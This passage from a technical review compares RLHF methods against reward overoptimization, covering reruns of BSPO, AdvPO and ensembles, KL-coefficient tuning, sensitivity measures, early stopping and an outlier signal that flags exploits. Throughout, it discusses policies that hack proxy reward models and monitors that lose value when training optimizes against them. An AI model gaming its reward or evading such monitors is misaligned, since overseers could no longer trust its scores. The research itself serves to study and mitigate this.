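In practice, SignCert-PO mostly reverses answers like the one in the middle row, although it is meant to catch exploits like the one in the last row. When Ono and colleagues grouped answers by multiplier, D_j was about the same in every group, while the size of A_j varied a lot. A version that ignored D_j scored 54.3 per cent in their main test, compared with 60.0 for the full method and 21.0 for the baseline. Most of the gain over the baseline therefore came from treating small differences in score as unreliable.

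### What is left after a sweep and an early stop?

The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that skips one normalization step. For the two smaller policies, Ono and colleagues tried six KL coefficients for Dr.GRPO (0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2) and six values of q from 0.1 to 0.5 for SignCert-PO. For the larger policies, they ran Dr.GRPO with only one KL coefficient but still chose q from six values. They chose each method's settings by win rate on the evaluation prompts. The table gives final win rates against reference answers, as judged by 8-billion-parameter gold models for the smaller policies and by GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones.

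| Task and policy | SFT model | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
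| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

About five sixths of the 39-point lead in the first row comes from running the baseline past its peak. The baseline's win rate reached 55.8 per cent during training and then collapsed, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 per cent. The gap between their best checkpoints is 6.3 points, which is probably real, since the two methods varied by only 2.0 and 0.7 points across three seeds. But Ono and colleagues chose the baseline's β by its final win rate, and a different β might have had a higher peak. DPO with a swept β peaked at 52.3 per cent.

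The range of coefficients also looks too low in places. With Qwen 1.5B on instructions, the policy scored 26.9 per cent at the best of the six coefficients, well below the SFT model's 37.8. A large enough β keeps the policy at the SFT model, so unless training itself did damage, the best value was above 0.2. SignCert-PO beats the SFT model by 10.8 points, half its 21.7-point lead over the baseline. For Qwen 3B on instructions, its lead over the SFT model is 2.9 points, which is within the noise.

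On summaries with Pythia 1B, the sweep includes no coefficient between 0.01 and 0.1, and the baseline finished at 21 per cent. In their study of reference resets, Ackermann and colleagues searched from 0.03 to 0.08 on the same task with a policy of the same size, and their policy with a fixed reference finished at 62.2 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the preference data and training schedule may differ, but the difference is large enough that the first baseline would probably have done better with a coefficient between 0.01 and 0.1.

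With Qwen 1.5B on summaries, SignCert-PO tied with the swept baseline. Its best q was 0.1, the smallest value tried, and setting q to zero would reduce SignCert-PO to the baseline. With Pythia 1B, the best q was 0.4, and SignCert-PO did no better than the baseline at 0.1. Ono and colleagues also compared the two methods on Pythia 1B at equal β. Both collapsed at β = 0.001, and SignCert-PO was ahead at 0.005 and 0.01, so it supplements a KL penalty rather than replacing it.

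Another option is to collect more preference data. The table below gives final win rates on summaries when the proxy was trained on more pairs, with β retuned for each amount. The SignCert-PO figures are the best of its six settings, and the results beyond 116,000 pairs come from single runs.

| Preference pairs | Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO | Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO | Qwen 1.5B, Dr.GRPO | Qwen 1.5B, SignCert-PO |
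|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| 5 times as many | 63.3% | 68.0% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| 10 times as many | 55.3% | 77.9% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| 20 times as many | 64.1% | 56.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Five times as much data improved the plain baseline by 42 points for Pythia and 28 for Qwen, more than SignCert-PO gained over the baseline on the smaller dataset. With the extra data, SignCert-PO led by about 1.5 points on Qwen, too little to distinguish from noise. On Pythia, it led by 22.6 points with ten times the data but trailed by 8 with twenty times, where the proxies had overfitted. The method is most useful when preference data is scarce and the reward model is weak, which is common because labels are expensive.

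Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers worked nearly as well as SignCert-PO. In a single run with Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO with retraining reached 57.6 per cent, and combining retraining with SignCert-PO reached 62.3 per cent.

### When another group reruns a method

Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code for either. AdvPO is the method from *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, mentioned in the fourth section. It uses the last-layer features of one reward model to estimate how uncertain each score is, and optimizes a pessimistic version of the reward. A common measure for this purpose is

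√(hᵀ M⁻¹ h)

where M sums hhᵀ over the reward model's training answers. Suppose an answer's feature vector has length 3. If it points in a direction where the training data has a total squared length of 10,000, the uncertainty is 0.03, but if that total is only 1, the uncertainty is 3. The penalty needs no ensemble, but it does need the reward model's training data.

AdvPO beat the swept baseline with Pythia 1B and on instructions with Qwen 1.5B. On summaries with Qwen 1.5B, it lost by 8.8 points, even after Ono and colleagues tried four strengths for AdvPO's penalty. None of the three comparisons tuned the stopping point, and AdvPO's final 47.0 per cent with Pythia 1B is below the baseline's peak of 55.8 per cent.

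BSPO did worse in the rerun than in the study that introduced it. It beat the swept baseline in all three small-model tests, and its 78.3 per cent on summaries with Qwen 1.5B was the best result of any method in that test. But it lost to a baseline with an unswept KL coefficient by 13.6 points with Pythia 2.8B and by 26.8 with Qwen 3B.

A faulty reimplementation could explain this. BSPO acts on PPO's value network, and Dr.GRPO doesn't have one, so the rerun can't be an exact copy unless Ono and colleagues added one. A simple coding error is less likely, because the same code did well with Qwen 1.5B. The results fit better with a limitation of the method itself. In the rerun, the preference data were sampled from the SFT model, so the supported tokens were mostly ones that model would already choose. Favoring those tokens protects the policy when the proxy is weak, but holds it back when the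 proxy is good enough to guide it beyond them. Dai and colleagues used a public dataset instead of samples from their starting model, which may have left their policy more room to improve. The larger-model results come from one seed each, so the size of the losses is uncertain.

One printed answer from the rerun also shows the weakness of checking tokens one at a time. Asked for the seven most iconic locations in Colorado, the BSPO policy named a national park and then repeated "Denver, Colorado" several times. This answer had the lowest gold score of the five methods shown, even though each token was probably a likely continuation of the one before.

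The uncertainty-weighted ensemble that Coste and colleagues favoured ended below the SFT model with Pythia 1B, at 6.1 per cent. The rerun used three models with 410 million parameters each, to match the size of a single proxy. Three 1-billion-parameter models scored 5.9 per cent, so member size doesn't explain the failure. Ono and colleagues list no search over the weight on disagreement, so an untuned weight could be part of the cause. Errors shared by the members are another likely cause, since every member learned from the same data and the policy had moved far from the SFT model. Without a sweep of that weight, we can't separate the two causes.

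The reimplemented BSPO took 25 to 32 per cent longer per training step than Dr.GRPO, and AdvPO took 45 to 53 per cent longer, while SignCert-PO took about the same time. A developer could use the extra time to test more values of β.

### How the tuning budgets compare

The table counts the settings that each comparison tried. "Ahead" and "behind" refer to final scores.

| Method and test | KL coefficients tried for the baseline | Settings tried for the method | Baseline's stopping point tuned? | Outcome |
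|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSPO, Dai and colleagues | Several, values not stated in the text | 4 values of V_min and 5 thresholds, as sensitivity tests | No | Ahead of the coefficients plotted |
| Constrained PPO, Dai and colleagues | Not swept in the main test | One target, from several PPO runs | No | Not tested against a swept baseline |
| SignCert-PO, Pythia 1B, summaries | 6 | 6 | No, but peak scores reported | Ahead by 39.0 points, or 6.3 at the peaks |
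| SignCert-PO, Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 6 | 6 | No | Level |
| SignCert-PO, Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 6 | 6 | No | Ahead by 21.7 points, but the baseline fell below the SFT model |
| SignCert-PO, larger policies | 1 | 6 | No | Not tested against a swept baseline |
| BSPO rerun, small policies | 6 | 3 | No | Ahead in all three tests |
| AdvPO rerun, small policies | 6 | 4 | No | Ahead in two tests, behind in one |
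| Ensemble rerun, small policies | 6 | None listed | No | Ahead in one test, behind in two |

None of these comparisons used the baseline's best stopping point when choosing settings. This matters most for Pythia 1B, where most of the difference disappears in the only available pair of peak scores. For the small policies, the methods were tuned over fairly similar numbers of settings, so unequal tuning budgets explain less of the gains here than the use of final scores and the gaps in the range of β.

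### New reward models from 2026

Two other methods change the reward model itself, and both can change the scale of its scores. As the third section showed, a fair test then needs a separate sweep of β for each reward model. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the usual weighted sum of features with

r(x, y) = θ · Φ

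where θ describes the answer and Φ holds weights shared by all answers. Every entry of both is zero or positive, and training charges for moving them away from a prior distribution that favours small values. The aim is for each answer to use only a few factors, and for superficial ones such as length or style to get a weight near zero. InfoRM, an earlier method, pursues a similar aim with an information bottleneck, a training objective that discourages a model from keeping irrelevant detail.

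Duan and colleagues report that their reward model substantially reduces overoptimization. But small weights alone may not remove a length bias, because a model that can use only a few factors is likely to keep length if it predicts people's choices well in the preference data. A stronger pull towards small values also shrinks the scores, which has the same effect on the policy as raising β.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, address the fact that the policy changes during training while the reward model doesn't. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and mixes them with the reward model's own representation of the answer:

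H = (1 − ω) H_policy + ω H_original

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training, so the policy's activations count for more later on. After each policy update, R2M also retrains a small part of the reward model on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group, using no new human labels. If an exploit gets the highest score, it becomes the preferred answer in its pair, and the update trains the reward model to favour it more.

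Adding R2M to RLOO, the PPO relative from the previous section, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points and the length-controlled win rate by 2.9 to 6.1, so some of the gain came from longer answers. On summaries it added 6.3 points. One term in R2M's loss is designed to widen the differences between scores in a group. With β fixed, wider differences weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, so R2M may have beaten RLOO partly by letting the policy move further. Three extra baselines isolate other parts of the method: a reward model pretrained on the gold preferences, R2M with its reward model frozen, and an ordinary reward model whose output layer keeps training. None of them controls for the wider score differences. Doing so would require running plain RLOO with its rewards scaled to the same spread, or sweeping β separately for each method.

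## Is a method useful if its main benefit is easier tuning?

Easier tuning helps a developer who can run only a few trials, as long as the method also works on setups its inventors didn't test. A tuned baseline may match a mitigation's peak score, but researchers usually find that peak with a gold reward model, while a developer has to pay people to judge the answers. A mitigation that works at almost any KL coefficient saves much of that expense, though it saves less if it adds coefficients that also need tuning.

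### What does a sweep cost a developer?

Every trial in a sweep needs a training run and an evaluation of the result. Researchers with a gold reward model can do the evaluation with little effort. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used β = 0.02 and 0.03 after a minimal search because the gold reward improved somewhat at those values.

Developers have to pay for tuning. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings to compare learning rates as well as KL coefficients. At the 400 comparisons per setting assumed in the second section, testing five coefficients at three stopping points each takes 6,000 comparisons.

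Training runs can also take a lot of compute. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a PPO run with a 13-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size took three days on a cluster of 256 TPU chips, while DPO took nine hours. Sweeping five coefficients would take about 15 days with PPO but less than two with DPO, so easier tuning saves more time with PPO. Testing more stopping points needs no extra training, but people still have to judge each checkpoint.

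One set of judgements may not be enough either, because the best stopping point depends on the skill being measured. When the same researchers trained their best model for three passes over the prompts, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, but its accuracy on school math peaked after one pass and its ability to follow precise instructions peaked after half a pass.

A strong language model can judge answers for much less than people can, which weakens the case for a method whose main benefit is easier tuning. But if the judge shares the proxy's preferences, it will favour a β that is too small, as AlpacaEval 2 did in that study.

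### When does the tuned baseline catch up?

Suppose a baseline scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 at five KL coefficients, while a mitigation scores 0.95 at all five. A developer tries some of the coefficients at random, without repeats, and keeps the best policy.

| Coefficients tried | Baseline's expected best score | Mitigation's score | Mitigation's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 | +0.33 |
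| 2 | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The second column shows the expected best score at each budget, as plotted in the second section. With two trials there are ten possible pairs of coefficients. The better score is 1.0 in four of them, 0.8 in three, 0.6 in two and 0.5 in one, so the expected best score is 0.81.

A paper that compares peak scores would report that the baseline wins by 0.05. The baseline is the better choice for a developer who can test all five coefficients, but one who can test at most three should choose the mitigation. That limit depends on how well the mitigation scores: if it scored 0.85 at every setting, it would lead only for developers who can run at most two trials.

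The table assumes the developer can always tell which policy is best. With noisy ratings, they would sometimes keep a worse one, so the baseline would need more trials to catch up.

The table also counts all trials equally, regardless of how much compute they use. If one run of the mitigation used as much compute as four baseline runs and their evaluations, the baseline would do better for the same compute. Ensembles may need less than that. In the PPO runs from *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, generating answers took more than 95 per cent of the training time, so scoring them with five reward models instead of one would add at most a fifth, or about 14 hours to a three-day run. Training four more reward models, at roughly ten hours each, would bring the extra time to about 54 hours. That is less than the 72 hours needed to try one more coefficient, though the ensemble also needs memory for five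 models.

### How do researchers measure sensitivity?

The curve shows how much a method depends on tuning for one task. A developer also needs to know whether a setting that worked on one project will work on the next. Researchers have studied this in reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity as the score it loses when one setting has to serve every task:

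Φ = (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(e, h)

E is the set of tasks, and Γ(e, h) is the score of setting h on task e. The first term picks the best setting for each task and averages the scores. The second picks the one setting with the best average. Raw scores on different tasks aren't comparable, so the researchers normalize them:

Γ(e, h) = (p(e, h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

Here p is the raw score, and p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all scores observed on that task. An invented example has two tasks, such as two preference datasets.

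| β | Baseline, task A | Baseline, task B | Mitigation, task A | Mitigation, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With the best β for each task, the baseline averages 0.95 and the mitigation 0.90. With one β for both tasks, the baseline's best average is 0.70 and the mitigation's is 0.875. Sensitivity, the difference between a method's two averages, is therefore 0.25 for the baseline and 0.025 for the mitigation.

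An algorithm's score at the best single setting for all tasks equals its score when tuned for each task minus its sensitivity, Φ. A change that raises the tuned score by 0.05 and the sensitivity by 0.10 therefore makes the algorithm 0.05 worse for someone who can't tune it for each task.

Adkins and colleagues tested 625 combinations of four PPO hyperparameters on five simulated robot tasks, with 200 runs per combination. All three ways of normalizing PPO's advantages raised both its tuned score and its sensitivity to hyperparameters. The tuned score rose more than sensitivity with the common method, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Sensitivity rose more with the other two, which divide by the gap between high and low percentiles. None of the normalization variants they tested clearly raised the tuned score while lowering sensitivity, although a common argument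 for normalization is that it makes tuning easier.

Two algorithms can have the same Φ even if one has a single sensitive hyperparameter and the other has a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count how few hyperparameters one can tune for each task and still keep 95 per cent of the fully tuned score.

Φ doesn't measure how badly a poor choice of settings performs, because both of its terms use only the best settings. A method that scores 1 at the same setting on every task and 0 at every other setting has a Φ of zero, but a developer who doesn't already know that setting would find it very hard to use. The expected-best curve would show this problem, so the two measures are most useful together. Φ also depends on which tasks the researchers include, and Adkins and colleagues warn that adding easy ones can make an algorithm look less sensitive.

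Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, require each algorithm to use one hyperparameter setting across all tasks. They run every setting a few times on every task and convert each score to the share of all observed scores below it. They then choose the setting with the highest average and rerun only that one many times.

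To check the procedure, they ran four algorithms 250 times per setting on six small control tasks, then resampled the results to simulate 10,000 papers. When the algorithms were tuned separately for each task with three runs per setting, their ranking was wrong in 7 to 54 per cent of the simulated papers, depending on the task. When each algorithm used one setting for all tasks, again chosen using three runs per setting, the overall ranking was correct in all 10,000. One algorithm looked reliable when tuned for each task but did worse than random play on two tasks with the shared setting.

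### Does a good coefficient carry over to the next setup?

The results of Eisenstein and colleagues on Helpfulness allow a rough version of this test, with the three reward model sizes in place of tasks. The table compares using β = 0.025 at every size with using the best β for each size.

| Reward model size | Single model, β = 0.025 | Single model, best β | Pretrain ensemble, β = 0.025 | Pretrain ensemble, best β |
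|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.35 | 1.43 | 1.22 | 1.75 |
| 770 million | 1.51 | 1.83 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.55 | 2.65 |
| Average | 1.16 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.23 |

Using one coefficient β throughout lowers the single model's result by 0.70 and the ensemble's by 0.21, so the ensemble's advantage is larger for a developer who reuses a coefficient than for one who retunes it. Another shared β might suit the single model better, so 0.70 is an upper limit on its sensitivity.

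*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters trained on the same preference data. The researchers tried β values between 0.01 and 0.05 and chose 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.0325 for the larger. Lowering β sharply reduced overall performance with the smaller reward model but had much less effect with the larger one. A larger reward model may therefore make tuning easier without a new method.

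Reward models score on different scales, and the third section showed that β has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward, so normalizing the scores should help the baseline's coefficients transfer. But differences in scale don't seem to be the only reason they fail to transfer. The PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* were fairly robust to differences in the range of scores, yet the two reward models still needed different coefficients. DPO has no reward model to normalize, and its best β varied 33-fold across the setups that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested.

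Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They made edited copies of a reward model that gave more or less credit for features such as headers and lists, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each copy. They ranked six of the edits by how much each widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. By step 200, the ranking was nearly the reverse of the ranking around step 25. It also reversed when they repeated the experiment with every reward model's scores starting at the same spread. Matching the spread on ordinary answers therefore doesn't make reward models behave alike once the policy has moved away from those answers.

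The same study suggests another reason why rescaling β might not work. If the KL penalty were the only restraint on the policy, the policy's long-run response to an edit would be proportional to 1/β. In the study's sweep, the response fell only about half as fast. The results fit a hidden penalty of about 0.0065 on top of β, and this penalty may come from the optimizer.

Suppose a developer doubles every score and raises β from 0.005 to 0.01 to compensate. If there is also a hidden penalty of 0.0065, the total penalty rises from 0.0115 to 0.0165. That is 0.00825 per unit of the original reward, 28 per cent weaker than before. Dividing the doubled scores by two instead of raising β would avoid this. The hidden penalty is still a conjecture. In a second test, it was about 0.003 when the edit increased the credit for formatting and zero when the edit reduced it.

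### When the mitigation needs tuning too

Mitigations often add coefficients to tune, such as the weight λ in an uncertainty-weighted ensemble. Reference resets add the number of steps between resets, which is easier to choose. Ackermann and colleagues found that more steps gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL distance, so a developer can use as many as the compute budget allows.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* introduces ε-DPO, which is meant to remove the need to choose β. For each preference pair, ε-DPO estimates how well the policy would separate the two answers at slightly larger and slightly smaller values of β, then moves β in whichever direction separates them better. This needs no extra passes through the model. The developer still has to choose a starting β and the step size ε.

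In the invented example, the mitigation's advantage shrinks if it adds a coefficient that also needs tuning. Suppose it still works equally well at every β, but the new coefficient has three possible values, which score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60. The mitigation's expected best score is then 0.80 after one trial, 0.92 after two and 0.95 after three. Its lead over the baseline after one trial falls from 0.33 to 0.18, and its lead after two falls from 0.14 to 0.11. The baseline still catches up at four trials.

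Researchers often show that a method is robust to its settings only on the setup where they developed it. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the KL penalty on each token by the original model's confidence, raised to an exponent. On an arithmetic task, the method slightly outperformed the standard penalty for exponents from 10 to 500, and performance collapsed at 10,000. The researchers expect the safe range to be quite different on other problems, because their model was extremely confident about most tokens. With an exponent of 500, a token with a confidence of 0.999 keeps 61 per cent of its penalty, while a token with a confidence of 0.9, which is plausible for ordinary text, keeps almost none.

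BSPO and uncertainty-weighted ensembles both looked robust in their developers' tests, but in the reruns described in the previous section, each did worse than the baseline with some of the policies that Ono and colleagues trained.

Chen and colleagues' evidence that ODIN needs less tuning also comes from one dataset and one starting model. Patterson and colleagues found that tuning on only two of their six tasks gave very unstable rankings across all six, even with 100 runs per setting.

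### Can a developer tune the baseline cheaply?

The value of a robust method also depends on how easily a developer can tune the baseline. Short pilot runs may reveal little about which β to choose. In the sweep by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the policy's initial response to an edited reward was about the same at β = 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01, but its eventual response was nearly twice as large at 0.0025 as at 0.01. It would have been hard to tell the coefficients apart in a 30-step pilot.

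Another option is to approximate several coefficients from one trained policy. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* uses an approximation in which the best policy at β/λ has the token scores

λ f + (1 − λ) f_SFT

before the model converts them to probabilities. Here f is the trained policy's score for a token and f_SFT is the SFT model's. Setting λ = 0.5 averages the two and approximates training at twice the β. A developer could therefore train once, compare several values of λ and retrain at the best one. This saves training runs but not human judgements, and it assumes that training came close to the best policy for its β.

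Decreasing β during training covers several penalty strengths in one run, though the developer still has to decide when to stop. Ackermann and colleagues divided β by the number of the current training round and got notably better results than with a fixed β, but not as good as with reference resets.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose ending a run after two consecutive falls in a held-out evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested the rule in a simulation where 60 per cent of the reinforcement learning runs overoptimized and the rest kept improving. It stopped 99 per cent of the overoptimizing runs and 1.5 per cent of the improving ones. A rule that ended runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38 per cent of the overoptimizing runs and stopped 25 per cent of the improving ones.

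Trends may be less clear in real runs than in the simulated ones. If three checkpoints are equally good, their noisy scores will fall twice in a row one time in six, however small the noise. Over seven equally good checkpoints, the rule has a 60 per cent chance of ending the run. Stopping does no harm if quality has levelled off, but the rule would also end runs that are improving too slowly for the gains to show through the noise. The rule needs evaluation scores throughout training, so it saves computation but doesn't reduce the need for gold labels.

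*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a signal that needs no human labels during training. It uses InfoRM, the information-bottleneck reward model mentioned in the previous section, to convert each answer into a short list of numbers, s. It then measures how far the answer lies from typical SFT answers:

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of s over the SFT model's answers. The signal is the share of the policy's answers that lie further out than, say, 99 per cent of SFT answers would. It starts near 1 per cent if the policy hasn't changed. In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as exploits tended to be the outliers. The paper proposes using the signal to stop early and to choose coefficients.

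A developer with an ordinary reward model can't use this signal, because outliers in that model's internal representation didn't reliably correspond to exploits. Using the signal therefore requires InfoRM and the coefficient that controls how much information it discards. A sharp rise in the signal also shows only that the policy has started giving unusual answers. The gold reward may still be increasing then if most of the other answers are getting better.

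Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a monitor can also lose its value when developers optimize against it. Using the signal to pick one of 20 checkpoints optimizes against it only slightly, while adding it to the training objective does so at every update. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also proposes a penalty on the same distance from SFT answers. With that penalty, training lowers the signal directly, so a low value is no longer independent evidence that the policy's answers are good.
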